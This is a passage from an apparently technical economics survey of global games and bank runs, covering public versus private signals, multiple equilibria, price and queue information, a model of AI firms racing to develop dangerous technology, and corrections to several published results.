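In the last row, a depositor can practically ignore z when judging the bank. But z still matters for judging how their own signal compares with other people's, because the signals are so close together that a very small difference in estimates is enough to put someone near the top.

The linear-game example that Weinstein and Yildiz took from Morris and Shin works in the same way. (Morris and Shin's own version has α/√β = 1 and a public signal of 1/3. They print 0.7 for the limiting cutoff, but their formula gives about 0.57.)

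With public noise of 0.022, however, an institution with θ = 0.8 has practically no chance of facing z = 0.3. If α/√β stays at 2, nearly every institution with θ above 0.5 survives and nearly every one below it fails, as with private signals alone.

In these formulas, the precision β describes both how well a person knows θ and how tightly other people's signals cluster. Ui separates the two by letting people's beliefs about the precision of their own signal differ from their beliefs about the precision of everyone else's. In the running example, suppose each depositor correctly believes their own noise is 0.1 but believes everyone else's is 0.05. The multiplier on θ* − z then doubles. A public signal with α = 20 can now support three different expectations about the critical state, because a depositor who thinks others are better informed also thinks small differences in signals correspond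 to large differences in rank.

### Hellwig's limit

With a public signal, a single equilibrium is guaranteed as noise vanishes only if the private noise vanishes fast enough. This requirement is demanding because the level of public noise below which several equilibria become possible depends on the square root of the private noise. If private noise falls from 0.1 to 0.001, that threshold falls only from 0.2 to 0.02. At the lower threshold, each private signal is twenty times as accurate as the public one.

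Hellwig (2002) proves the general result in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*. As both signals become more precise, the set of equilibria approaches the set under common knowledge if the public signal's variance shrinks at more than half the rate of the private signal's variance, that is, if α/√β grows without bound.

Hellwig links the condition on the two variances to common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. The same condition determines whether common p-belief converges to common knowledge. Rank beliefs suggest why. In the electronic mail game, doubt spread because each person thought the other was about as likely as not to be a step behind. With a public signal,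 someone whose private signal is unusually low expects others to have signals closer to z. As α/√β grows, that person becomes almost sure that any given depositor has a higher signal, so the chain of doubts cannot start.

An earlier version, *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium* (Hellwig 2000), concludes more bluntly that the critique of multiple equilibria in Morris and Shin's 1998 currency paper is not robust, because several equilibria survive in the limit as long as there is some valuable public information. The later condition on the rates is a better guide, because the public signal is informative in every row of the table above, yet there is never more than one equilibrium. An observer can't tell from either limit which case a particular bank is in, because that depends on the actual values of α and β.

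### Why the news decides what precision does

In the range where the equilibrium is unique, a more precise public signal can raise or lower the critical state θ*. If the signal is z = 0.3, raising its precision α from 10 to 20 lifts θ* from about 0.63 to 0.875. A bank with a strength of 0.65 would survive the first announcement and fail after the second, although the announced strength is 0.3 in both cases. If z = 0.7, the same increase in precision lowers θ* from about 0.37 to 0.125.

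In the equation, α multiplies the difference between θ* and z, so greater precision strengthens the effect of both bad and good news. Depositors respond more to a more precise announcement because they learn more about the bank from it and because they know that everyone else will give it more weight.

Metz proves the general version. More precise public information raises the critical state if

θ* > z + Φ⁻¹(c)/(2√(α + β))

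and lowers it if the inequality is reversed. More precise private information lowers the critical state if

θ* > z + Φ⁻¹(c)/√(α + β)

and otherwise raises it. When c = 1/2, both comparisons depend only on whether z is below or above 0.5, and the two kinds of precision always work against each other. With z = 0.3 and α = 20, for instance, halving the private noise to 0.05 brings θ* back down from 0.875 to 0.63. After good news, with z = 0.7, the same improvement raises it from 0.125 to 0.37, because people pay less attention to the reassuring announcement.

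Whether an announcement is bad news depends on the cost of withdrawing, c. If c = 0.3, people leave once the risk of failure reaches 30 per cent, and the dividing line between good and bad news is at about 0.73 when α = 10. An announcement of 0.6 is therefore bad news, and raising α from 10 to 20 raises the critical state θ* from about 0.76 to 0.87. For announcements between about 0.725 and 0.74, more precision, whether public or private, lowers θ*.

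Because announcements are correct on average, Metz concludes from these results that more precise public information makes a crisis less likely in a sound economy and more likely in a weak one. This is true of a typical announcement. For a bank with θ = 0.65, an accurate announcement of 0.65 lowers the critical state to about 0.40 at α = 10 and to 0.17 at α = 20, so the margin of safety grows.

But announcements contain errors, and averaging over them reverses the conclusion in this example. Without a public signal, the bank at 0.65 never fails. At α = 10 it fails if z is below about 0.26, which has a probability of 11 per cent. At α = 20 the threshold rises to 0.46 and the probability to 19 per cent. As α rises, large errors become rarer, but people respond more strongly to the errors that remain. A weak bank benefits for the same reason. A bank at 0.35 has an 11 per cent chance of survival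 at α = 10 and a 19 per cent chance at α = 20. At α = 40, the chance that the bank at 0.65 fails ranges from 6 to 36 per cent, depending on which equilibrium people expect when there are several.

The errors in private signals cancel out across a large population, but everyone shares the error in the public signal z. A regulator who must choose an announcement's precision before knowing its content is choosing among these odds.

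### The publicity multiplier

Morris and Shin measure the extra effect of public news by asking how much a person's private signal must improve to offset a slightly worse public signal, z. For someone who cared only about estimating θ, the private signal would have to rise by α/β for each unit that z falls. In equilibrium it must rise by more, because worse public news also makes other people more likely to withdraw. The publicity multiplier is the ratio of the equilibrium rise to α/β.

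Suppose in the example that α = 20 and z slips from 0.50 to 0.49. A private signal 0.002 higher would be enough to keep a depositor's estimate unchanged. But the critical state rises from 0.5 to about 0.54 and the cutoff to about 0.549, so the depositor needs a signal 0.049 higher to remain indifferent. The multiplier is about 25. It is about 8 at α = 10, and it grows without limit as α approaches 25, beyond which some values of z give more than one equilibrium.

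The multiplier is also largest when the news is middling. With α still at 20 but z = 0.3, it is only about 5. According to Szkup, this is because people have less reason to worry about what others will do when public news already makes the outcome fairly clear.

Szkup also corrects Morris and Shin's claim that the multiplier is very small when private information is very accurate. By their own formula, it grows without limit as private noise shrinks. If private noise falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example while α stays at 20 and z at 0.5, the multiplier rises from 25 to about 44. Morris and Shin were still right that public news matters little in this case, because the weight of the public signal relative to the private signal falls from 0.2 to 0.002. A fall of 0.01 in z now raises the cutoff by less than 0.001, compared with 0.049 when the noise was 0.1.

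The same multiplier applies to anything else that changes people's payoffs without changing the institution's resistance to withdrawals, such as the cost of withdrawing. Szkup infers that the publicity multiplier is not special. In one sense it still involves publicity, because the model assumes that everyone knows the cost and knows that others know it. When the cost changes, people therefore respond partly to how they expect others to respond.

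Morris and Shin suggest several places to look for the effect. One is conference calls that brief hundreds of market participants at once, which they think move markets more than giving each participant the same information separately. Another is Michael Chwe's 1998 study of Super Bowl advertising. Advertisers pay more per viewer to reach the Super Bowl's very large audience, and Chwe finds that the premium comes from sellers of goods that people want more when others buy them too, such as computers and beer, rather than batteries. Morris and Shin acknowledge that the test is indirect. It also relies on Chwe's judgment about which goods people want more when others buy them.

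### Better private information

In the threshold game without a public signal, the precision of private signals has no effect on the critical state, which is always 1 − c. *Speculative Attacks* (Heinemann and Illing 2000; final version 2002) finds that precision does have an effect when the reward for a successful attack depends on the fundamentals. In its currency game, as in Morris and Shin's, attackers profit more when the economy is weaker. Private signals are uniformly distributed within ε of the truth. In this setting, more precise private information lowers the probability of an attack.

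For example, suppose that breaking the peg takes a share θ of the speculators, that success earns each attacker 1 − θ, and that attacking costs 0.25 whether or not it succeeds. Their equilibrium conditions then give

θ* = 1 − √(0.25/(1 + ε)).

The critical state is about 0.56 when ε = 0.3, about 0.52 when ε = 0.1, and 0.5 in the limit as ε approaches 0. Noise encourages attacks because it makes both very weak and very strong fundamentals seem possible. Attacking a very weak economy would earn an unusually large profit, but attacking a very strong one would cost no more than any other failed attack. If the reward for a successful attack is constant, this asymmetry and the effect of precision both disappear.

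Heinemann and Illing warn that the result depends on uniform noise. Heinemann's later survey, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, presents it alongside results by Metz and others for normal noise, where public and private information both have ambiguous effects. The two findings about private information also rest on different mechanisms. In Metz's model, better private information matters only because it makes speculators rely less on the public signal, so it helps after bad news and does harm after good news. Heinemann and Illing's model has no public signal, and better private information removes the prospect of an exceptionally large profit.

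Their paper also distinguishes public information about θ from public events unrelated to θ, such as sunspots. If the game has a unique equilibrium, the elimination of strategies from both ends works the same way whatever sunspot everyone observes, so the sunspot cannot change what people do. An announcement about the bank can affect withdrawals because it changes what depositors think about the bank and about one another's signals. Sunspots can play the role that Diamond and Dybvig gave them only when there are several equilibria.

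Heinemann and Illing therefore disagree with Morris and Shin's 1998 advice that public announcements could stabilise a currency by restoring common knowledge. With very precise private signals, a peg whose fundamentals are slightly above the critical state is safe. Making those fundamentals common knowledge would create a second equilibrium in which speculators successfully attack the peg. Common knowledge could also save a peg slightly below the critical state. Heinemann and Illing suggest that governments instead give reliable information to anyone who asks, without announcing it, so that speculators can never be certain that others have the same information at the same moment.

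## Prices, policies and observed withdrawals as public signals

Until now the public signal has come from outside the game, so its precision α stays the same when private signals improve. Andrew Atkeson objected to this assumption in a published comment on *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin 2001). Real crises involve financial markets, whose prices reveal some of what people privately know. If a price revealed everything, θ would be common knowledge again, and both equilibria would return. In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning (2006) credit Atkeson with this point and illustrate it with Argentina's 2001–2002 crisis. The peso's forward rate and bank deposits deteriorated steadily throughout 2001, and anyone following the news could see both.

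### How a market publishes private knowledge

In Angeletos and Werning's model, people trade an asset that pays θ before playing the threshold game. The quantity for sale varies at random and nobody observes it, so the price never fully reveals θ. A low price may mean that others have bad signals or only that more of the asset is for sale. Each trader buys an amount equal to the expected profit per unit divided by the product of the variance of that profit and a coefficient of risk aversion, γ.

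Suppose that the price p works as a public signal with precision α. A trader's estimate of θ is then (βx + αp)/(α + β), with variance 1/(α + β). The expected profit per unit is β(x − p)/(α + β), so the trader's demand is

β(x − p)/γ.

Across the whole population the private errors cancel, and total demand is β(θ − p)/γ. If supply has mean zero and standard deviation s, demand equals supply when

p = θ − (γ/β) × supply.

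The price is therefore a noisy reading of θ, as supposed, and its precision is

**α = β²/(γs)².**

Better-informed traders bet more heavily on any gap between their signal and the price, so the price responds more to θ and less to the random supply. Doubling β quadruples α. A single equilibrium is guaranteed only if α/√β is at most √(2π), about 2.51. Here that ratio equals β^(3/2)/(γs)², which grows without limit as private noise shrinks.

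Take c = 1/2 as before, and let γs be about 31.6, so that the price has a precision of 10 when private noise is 0.1.

| Private noise | Noise in the price | α/√β with the price | α/√β with a fixed announcement (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Several equilibria become possible once private noise falls below about 0.074. When it is 0.05, there are three equilibria at any price between about 0.25 and 0.75. At a price of 0.5, nearly all institutions with a strength between 0 and 1 fail in one equilibrium, and nearly all survive in another. Less noise in the asset's supply has the same effect as less private noise.

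Private signals can become public without a market. Angeletos and Werning imagine a talk show on which N randomly chosen people announce their private signals. The average has precision Nβ, so α/√β equals N√β. With private noise of 0.1, a single guest brings the ratio to 10, four times the limit.

The result depends on how the market aggregates information. Suppose the asset's payment also varies for reasons unrelated to θ. Private signals cannot remove this risk, so traders always limit their bets, and the noise in the price cannot fall below a certain level. In the example, if this extra variation has a standard deviation of 0.04, there is one equilibrium when private noise is 0.1, several when it is 0.03, and one again when it is 0.005. Angeletos and Werning prove that the equilibrium in this version is always unique once private signals are precise enough. This version may be more realistic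 for a bank whose shares move mostly with the wider stock market.

Better private information can also make the outcome depend more on luck, even while there is still only one equilibrium. Suppose supply is one standard deviation above normal, which lowers the price for reasons unrelated to the bank. The strength the bank needs to survive then rises from 0.5 to 0.56 if private noise is 0.2, to 0.62 if it is 0.1, and to 0.65 if it is 0.08. If the public signal were instead an announcement with a fixed precision of 10, an equally unlucky error would raise the required strength to 0.74, 0.62 and 0.60 at those same noise levels, so better private information would protect the bank.

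### When withdrawals move the price

A bank's shares are worth less if its depositors run. Angeletos and Werning therefore also consider an asset that pays more when fewer people withdraw. A high price reassures depositors, so fewer withdraw and the asset pays more, which can justify the high price. Over some range of prices, demand for the asset rises with its price, and the market can clear at three different prices.

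In this version, depositors who see a given price have only one sensible response, but the price itself can be either high with few withdrawals or low with many. Unrelated variation in the payment no longer restores uniqueness when private signals are very precise, because the payment becomes more sensitive to θ as private information improves.

In *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2006) model a currency attack that takes place within the market itself. The price in their model is the domestic interest rate, which gathers private information as the asset price does but can also force the central bank to devalue. They examine how the number of equilibria depends on whether the bank devalues because it has lost too many reserves or because high interest rates have become too painful. According to Angeletos and Werning, a similar multiplicity appears in this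 model. In Angeletos and Werning's baseline model, by contrast, the market only provides information and does not itself affect whether the peg survives.

### What a defence reveals

Governments and central banks usually act before an attack. A central bank may, for example, publicly raise interest rates to make speculation expensive. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies what people infer from such a move. A very weak regime gains too little from a defence to justify it, and a very strong one doesn't need it, so a defence suggests that the regime is somewhere in between.

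A simplified example shows how this can produce several equilibria. A regime that survives gets a payoff of θ − w, its strength minus the share of people who attack. A defensive move lowers the regime's payoff by 0.3 and doesn't affect the attackers' payoffs. Private noise is 0.1 and c is 1/2. If people ignore the move, no regime makes it, and regimes with θ below 0.5 fall, as they would if the move weren't available.

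But people may instead call off their attack whenever they see the regime defend itself. A regime below 0.3 still won't do so, since the defence would cost more than survival is worth, even if nobody attacked. Regimes above about 0.40 don't defend themselves either, because the attack they face would cost them less than 0.3. Those in between do, and nobody attacks them, because people who see the defence know that the regime will survive if nobody attacks. The collapse point is now 0.3. A regime at 0.35 survives or falls depending on how people interpret its defence, although private signals alone would have left a single equilibrium. The subtitle of the 2006 paper refers to "policy traps" because the policymaker has to do whatever people expect of a regime that will survive.

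Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, conclude instead that a regime on the brink of collapse abstains from propaganda while the opposition campaigns. In their model, the regime spends resources to make citizens' private signals look better, and an opposition leader does the same to make them look worse. At the tipping point, the regime's strength equals the attack against it, so survival is worth nothing to it, but the opposition still has a fixed prize to win.

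This conclusion assumes that citizens take their signals at face value and infer nothing from propaganda or silence. If they did, propaganda would be informative, because neither side in the model campaigns when θ is below 0 or above 1. Lukyanov and Makhmudova's solution also fits their conclusion badly. When c = 1/2, the levels of propaganda and counter-propaganda at the critical state are positive and equal. This is probably because the regime chooses before it knows how many committed opponents will turn out, and persuasion is still worthwhile if few of them do.

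### Surviving an attack

An institution can also reveal its strength simply by surviving an attack. In Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan's 2007 paper on dynamic regime change, people can attack repeatedly and gain private information between attacks. If an attack brings down every institution with strength θ up to some level, everyone knows that a survivor is stronger than that. This public signal contains no noise, but it only rules out weak fundamentals.

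When an encouraging public signal (z = 0.7, α = 10) accompanies private noise of 0.1, the first critical state is about 0.37. If the institution survives and nobody learns anything more, no second attack can occur. Survival rules out states below that level, so anyone who was only just willing to attack before is no longer willing.

If people's private information then improves until its noise is 0.01, they give less weight to the encouraging public signal, and without the news of survival the critical state would rise to about 0.49. With that news, there are at least two possible outcomes. Either nobody attacks, since everyone knows that the institution is safe if nobody does, or people attack again and bring down institutions with strengths up to about 0.49. A bank at 0.45 that has survived one run may or may not face a fatal second one, although its condition hasn't changed and α/√β is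 only 0.1, far below the limit. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan conclude that fundamentals may determine whether an institution eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks.

### Watching the queue

Depositors can also watch one another. Angeletos and Werning replace the price with a noisy public report of the share who withdraw. They transform the share by Φ⁻¹, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 16 per cent becomes −1, and add the error on that scale. If the error has standard deviation e, the report is as informative about θ as a public signal with precision β/e².

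With private noise of 0.1, this allows several equilibria whenever e is below about 2, even though such a report can be very inaccurate. If half of the depositors have withdrawn and e is 1.9, there is almost a one-in-three chance that the reported share is below 3 per cent or above 97 per cent. The report is still quite informative about θ, because when private signals are precise, a small difference in θ determines whether many depositors withdraw or only a few.

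In the model, people respond to a count that already includes their own responses. Angeletos and Werning concede that this clashes with standard game theory, but they obtain similar results when some people move early and the rest see a noisy public report of what the early movers did.

Private observation of others can have the same effect. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, describe a queue that forms before a bank opens. Each depositor privately sees, with some error, how far the queue exceeds or falls short of what the bank can survive. In equilibrium, nobody in the queue wants to leave it and nobody outside wants to join. Grafenhofer and Kuhle prove that several such equilibria exist if the standard deviation of the error is below 1/√(2π), about 0.4.

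With an observation error of 0.2, an extra 1 per cent of depositors in the queue can lead almost another 2 per cent to join, and they can lead almost another 4 per cent to join. With an error of 0.5, an extra 1 per cent brings in at most 0.8 per cent, who bring in at most 0.64 per cent, and the increases shrink towards zero. Grafenhofer and Kuhle state that poor observation leaves a single equilibrium, though their formal results cover only precise observation.

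Private information about θ behaves differently because it reveals so little about how many others are withdrawing. Grafenhofer and Kuhle show that a private signal in the standard game also measures how many others withdraw, but the standard deviation of its error on the Φ⁻¹ scale is always 1, however precisely the signal measures θ. A depositor at the cutoff can learn roughly how many others are withdrawing by looking at the queue, but not by getting more precise information about the bank's accounts.

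### Watching a rival

When others can see a person's choice, they can respond to it, so visibility changes incentives as well as beliefs. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that develop a dangerous technology, motivated by the case of AI companies. Development by either firm risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm can stop for good, and its rival learns of this after a random delay. Above a certain level of risk, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, although this is not a threshold game and neither firm has a private signal of θ.

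In the main numerical case, the discount rate is 0.1 and disaster arrives at a rate of 1 per unit of time while development continues. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. Each firm fears that the other may be a type that never stops. The odds that a rival is rational are only 0.09, a probability of about 8 per cent. News of a stop arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω.

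If ω is below about 0.43, an average observation delay of more than 2.3, two rational firms can stop simultaneously in equilibrium. Each might prefer to continue until it had confirmed that the other had stopped, but waiting that long would be too risky. Faster observation reduces this risk. Above 0.43, simultaneous stopping is no longer an equilibrium, and until ω reaches about 1.79, both firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. Above 1.79, an average delay of less than 0.56, a firm can benefit from stopping first in the hope that its rival will see this and follow.

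Even with instant observation, Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the probability that two rational firms never stop is about 30 per cent at this level of trust. The harm in the intermediate range comes from combining faster observation with deep distrust. If both firms are known to be rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is longer than 15, and both firms eventually stop at any shorter delay.

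### What the objection leaves of uniqueness

These models are consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which still holds whenever α/√β is small enough. But they undermine the common argument that the theorem applies in a crisis because people are well informed, so private noise is small and there should be a single equilibrium. If prices in a liquid market reflect the institution's strength, good private information is a reason to expect several equilibria. The theorem is more likely to apply to a small bank with no traded shares and no visible queue, or where prices respond mostly to other things. Elsewhere the ratio has to be measured, and some researchers have tried to estimate it from coups.

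The slides for Morris and colleagues' work on common belief list the argument about prices among recent criticisms of global games, along with Christopher Sims's complaint that debates about relative precision have no conceptual basis if nobody knows what the signals are in real life. Rank beliefs help with both criticisms, since researchers could ask depositors about them without knowing how precise any signal is. In the market example with private noise of 0.05 and a price of 0.5, the person at the cutoff in the worst equilibrium expects more than 99 per cent of others to have lower signals.

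Private learning can also undo the result if it is fast enough, even without a price or public report. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui 2025) studies a model in which past choices change current conditions, as when earlier withdrawals drain a bank's reserves, while people keep learning about θ. In the long run, people take the risk-dominant action if the precision of their beliefs grows more slowly than the square of time. Fear or confidence spreads a little further each period, by a distance roughly proportional to the remaining noise. These steps eventually reach everyone if the noise shrinks slowly, but if it shrinks quickly the spread stalls, and an early shock can decide the outcome permanently. Learning is slow in this sense when people get one new independent signal per period, and fast when they meet at random each period and share everything they know, as worried depositors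 might.

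## What the tails of the noise imply near the point of collapse

Normally distributed noise has no upper or lower limit, so however strong an institution is, someone in a large enough population will receive a signal bad enough to make them leave. But the share of people in this tail shrinks very quickly as signals become more precise, and it is usually far too small to bring the institution down, so the tail alone doesn't make private information dangerous.

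Suppose again that c = 1/2 and there is no public signal. The cutoff x* and the critical state θ* are then both 0.5, whatever the standard deviation σ of the private noise. The share of people who withdraw is Φ((x* − θ)/σ). For a bank with θ = 0.6, this gives the following results.

| Private noise (σ) | Share who withdraw at θ = 0.6 | Strength at which only 1% withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.73 |
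| 0.05 | 2.3% | 0.62 |
| 0.02 | 3 in 10 million | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | practically nobody | 0.52 |

The share of depositors who withdraw depends only on how many standard deviations separate the bank from the cutoff. Whatever the value of σ, a bank at the critical state loses half of its depositors, and a bank one standard deviation stronger loses 16 per cent. More precise signals therefore narrow the range of banks near the fragile point, but they never remove the point itself. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that a bank survives but loses more than 1 per cent of its depositors is 23 per cent when σ is 0.1 and 2.3 per cent when σ is 0.01.

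None of these withdrawals brings down the bank at 0.6, which fails only if it loses 60 per cent of its depositors. Even with ten depositors, the same cutoff and σ = 0.1, the chance that six or more withdraw is about 0.2 per cent. Public news can do much more damage because it moves the cutoff for everyone. With a public signal of z = 0.3 and precision α = 20, the cutoff rises to 0.99. A bank at 0.9 then loses 82 per cent of its depositors, compared with 0.003 per cent when the cutoff is 0.5.

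### When one withdrawal is enough

The tail can cause a collapse by itself only if very few withdrawals are needed. In the extreme case, the institution fails if any one of n people withdraws, as a partnership might if each partner had the right to dissolve it. If each person withdraws independently with probability p, the institution fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With the cutoff still at 0.5 and θ at 0.6, the chance of failure is as follows.

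| Private noise (σ) | n = 2 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 4.5% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.03 | 0.09% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.00006% | 0.03% | 25% |
| 0.015 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.001% |

For any fixed number of people, the risk disappears as the noise shrinks, but failure becomes certain as that number grows with the noise held at any fixed level. A claim about what happens "in the limit" is therefore meaningless unless the order of the limits is specified.

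If both change together, the outcome depends on how quickly the noise shrinks. Let d be the distance between θ and the cutoff. The probability that one person withdraws is roughly e^(−d²/2σ²), so the expected number of withdrawals is roughly n times that. It is small only if

σ < d/√(2 ln n).

With d = 0.1, this limit is about 0.027 for a thousand people, 0.019 for a million and 0.016 for a billion. Population size matters little because the normal distribution has thin tails.

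The Cauchy distribution looks much like the normal one near its centre, but its tails are fatter, so large values are far more common. If the private noise had a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.02, 6 per cent of depositors would withdraw from the bank at 0.6, compared with 3 in 10 million under normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The scale would have to be about 0.00003 to keep the risk of any withdrawal among a thousand depositors at 10 per cent.

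These calculations hold the cutoff fixed, but people would change it if they knew how fragile the institution was. With a flat prior, a person at the cutoff has a one-in-n chance of having the lowest signal, so in a group of a thousand, that person is 99.9 per cent sure that somebody else will withdraw and destroy the institution. At every σ, hardly anyone would stay unless staying was worthwhile regardless. The institution is then weak because any one departure is fatal, and the quality of people's information makes little difference.

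### A limit with the wrong sign

*Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) uses a two-person example of this kind to argue that more precise information makes collapse more likely. The state θ is 1 if continuing is profitable and 0 otherwise. Each person sees θ plus normal noise with standard deviation s and withdraws if their signal is below a cutoff x*. If either withdraws, the institution fails permanently and all later payoffs are zero (absorbing failure).

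Kirk considers what happens when θ = 1 and the cutoff settles at some value below 1 as the noise disappears. Equation 5 gives each person's probability of withdrawing as Φ((x* − 1)/s), and equation 6 gives the probability of failure as

1 − [1 − Φ((x* − 1)/s)]².

Both are correct, but the probability of failure approaches 0 as s approaches zero, not 1 as Equation 7 states. Because x* − 1 is negative, (x* − 1)/s goes to minus infinity, where Φ approaches 0. Equation 7 instead uses the limit of Φ at plus infinity, which is 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probability of failure is 29 per cent when s = 0.5, 4.5 per cent when s = 0.25 and less than one in a million when s = 0.1.

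A related mistake affects the longer proof in the appendix. At every level of noise, there is some chance that at least one person gets a bad enough signal to withdraw. Kirk infers that this chance stays above some fixed positive number as the noise vanishes, but a probability can be positive at every noise level and still approach zero.

The example's payoffs are also a problem, because they make continuing never worse than withdrawing. Withdrawing yields zero, while continuing yields a positive payoff if θ = 1 and both people continue, and zero otherwise. Kirk's condition for the cutoff sets a product of positive numbers equal to zero, which no finite cutoff can satisfy. If each person expects the other to continue whatever signal the other receives, continuing is the best reply at every signal. So there is an equilibrium without any failures, however precise the signals are.

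A small change to the payoffs makes the example work, but for a reason unrelated to the tails of the noise. Suppose withdrawing yields 0.3, continuing yields 1 if θ = 1 and both people continue, and 0 otherwise, and the two states are equally likely. Without any information, both can continue in equilibrium, because each expects to earn 0.5, and the institution never fails. With very precise signals, there is an equilibrium in which both continue when θ = 1 and both withdraw when θ = 0, so the institution fails half of the time. Information reduces the chance of survival here only by revealing when the institution is worthless, in which case each person gets 0.3 by withdrawing and would get nothing by continuing.

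If the noise does not vanish, part of Kirk's argument still holds. An institution that any one person can destroy always faces some risk from a mistaken signal, and the risk builds up over time because a failure cannot be undone. If s = 0.25 and people receive fresh signals each round and respond only to the latest one, a 4.5 per cent risk per round becomes about 90 per cent over 50 rounds. An institution exactly at the cutoff has a 75 per cent chance of failing in a single round at any level of noise. But away from the cutoff, better information helps a sound institution here too. Halving s to 0.125 reduces the risk over 50 rounds from 90 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

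Listings of Kirk's January paper show no revision up to June 2026. A follow-up from February, *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (Kirk, 2026), describes the earlier result more cautiously, as showing that precision "can" reduce survival. It also applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ to a bank whose reserves are one withdrawal away from running out, where n is the number of depositors and p is the probability that a depositor is "weak", meaning that their cost of waiting is high enough that they prefer to withdraw. With a thousand depositors and p at 1 per cent, the bank is almost certain to fail.

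This use of the formula is sound because p describes depositors' circumstances and does not shrink when their information improves. But the conclusion depends heavily on how close the bank already is to ruin. If 21 simultaneous withdrawals were needed to exhaust the reserves, the same thousand depositors would have only about a 0.15 per cent chance of bringing the bank down. Kirk's general theorems about irreversible failure rest on a separate argument about how the chance of survival varies with beliefs.

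### Personal misfortune or a general decline

An extreme signal can also matter because of what its recipient infers about everyone else. Morris and Yildiz build their theory of crises on this inference. They use a version of the linear game in which people differ in how much they gain from staying. A person with return x gets x − w by staying and 0 by withdrawing, where w is again the share who withdraw. The return is

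x = y + σz, with z = η + ε.

Everyone knows y, the return they expected beforehand. The common shock η is the same for everyone, while the private shock ε differs from person to person. In this model σ sets the size of both shocks, not only the private one. People know their own return, so they can work out z, but they cannot tell how much of it is common and how much is private. The fundamental is the average return, θ = y + ση.

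Let R(z) be the rank belief of someone with shock z, which is the share of others they expect to have a lower shock. Suppose that people withdraw when their shock is below some cutoff ẑ. Someone exactly at the cutoff earns y + σẑ by staying, minus the share of others they expect to withdraw, which is R(ẑ). They are indifferent when

**R(ẑ) = y + σẑ.**

Any solution to this equation is an equilibrium, because people with higher shocks have higher returns and expect more of the others to stay. If there are several solutions, withdrawing is the only rationalizable action for anyone whose shock is below the lowest solution, and staying is the only one for anyone whose shock is above the highest. Between the two, either action can be rationalizable.

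The right-hand side is a straight line that is nearly flat when σ is small, so the number of solutions depends mainly on the shape of R. That shape depends on the tails of the two shocks but not on y or σ.

Suppose first that both shocks are normal with a variance of 1. Someone with z = −4 attributes half of it to the common shock and half to their own bad luck. They therefore expect other people's shocks to be centred on −2, with a variance of 3/2. This gives R(z) = Φ(z/√6), so R(−4) is about 5 per cent. A person whose return has collapsed believes almost everyone else is better off, and so has good reason to expect them to stay.

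Now suppose the common shock has fat tails. In *Grievance Shocks and Coordination in Collective Action*, Correa, Nandong and Shadmehr apply the model to protests and illustrate it with standard normal private shocks and a Cauchy common shock with a scale of 0.5. Half of these common shocks are smaller than 0.5 in absolute value, but about 3 per cent are larger than 10. Fat tails make quite a difference to the share of others that a person expects to be worse off after a large shock.

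| Own shock (z) | Expected share worse off, normal common shock | Expected share worse off, Cauchy common shock |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 34% | 29% |
| −2 | 21% | 21% |
| −4 | 5% | 33% |
| −10 | 0.002% | 44% |
| −20 | practically 0 | 47% |

For moderate shocks, the two columns are similar, and in both a worse shock makes people think they have been unluckier than others. With a Cauchy common shock, this reverses somewhere beyond −2, and worse shocks make people less sure that they have been unluckier. A private shock of −10 is practically impossible under a normal distribution, but a common shock of −10 is only rare under a Cauchy distribution. Someone with z = −10 therefore concludes that nearly all of the shock is common, and has little idea whether their small private part is positive or negative.

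The shape of the tail explains why the same does not happen when both shocks are normal. Near −10, the Cauchy density changes little over the usual range of private shocks, so it acts almost like a flat prior, under which a person is equally likely to have any rank. The normal density is so steep there that a common shock of −9 is thousands of times more likely than one of −10. With normal shocks, people therefore attribute the same fraction of a shock to their own bad luck, however large the shock is.

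Morris and Yildiz also give a much simpler example. Private shocks are equally likely to take any value between −1/2 and 1/2. With probability π there is no common shock, and otherwise the common shock could take any value. If z is between −1/2 and 1/2, nobody can tell whether there was a common shock, and R(z) = 1/2 + πz. If z is outside that range, there must have been one, and R(z) is exactly 1/2. If π = 0.4, someone with a shock of −0.49 expects only about 30 per cent of others to be worse off, while someone with a shock of −0.51 expects 50 per cent. If both have a return of 0.4 and σ is small, the first can reasonably stay but the second has to withdraw.

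### Why a sudden fall is worse than a slow one

Morris and Yildiz prove that after a large enough negative shock, withdrawing is the only rationalizable action for anyone whose return is below one half, the range in which withdrawing is risk-dominant. The proof follows from the shape of R. In the Cauchy example, someone with a return of 0.3 and a shock of −4 expects 33 per cent of others to be worse off. If those people withdraw, staying loses money. People with even worse shocks have lower returns and rank beliefs closer to one half, so they cannot justify staying either, and the person with a shock of −4 cannot count on them to stay.

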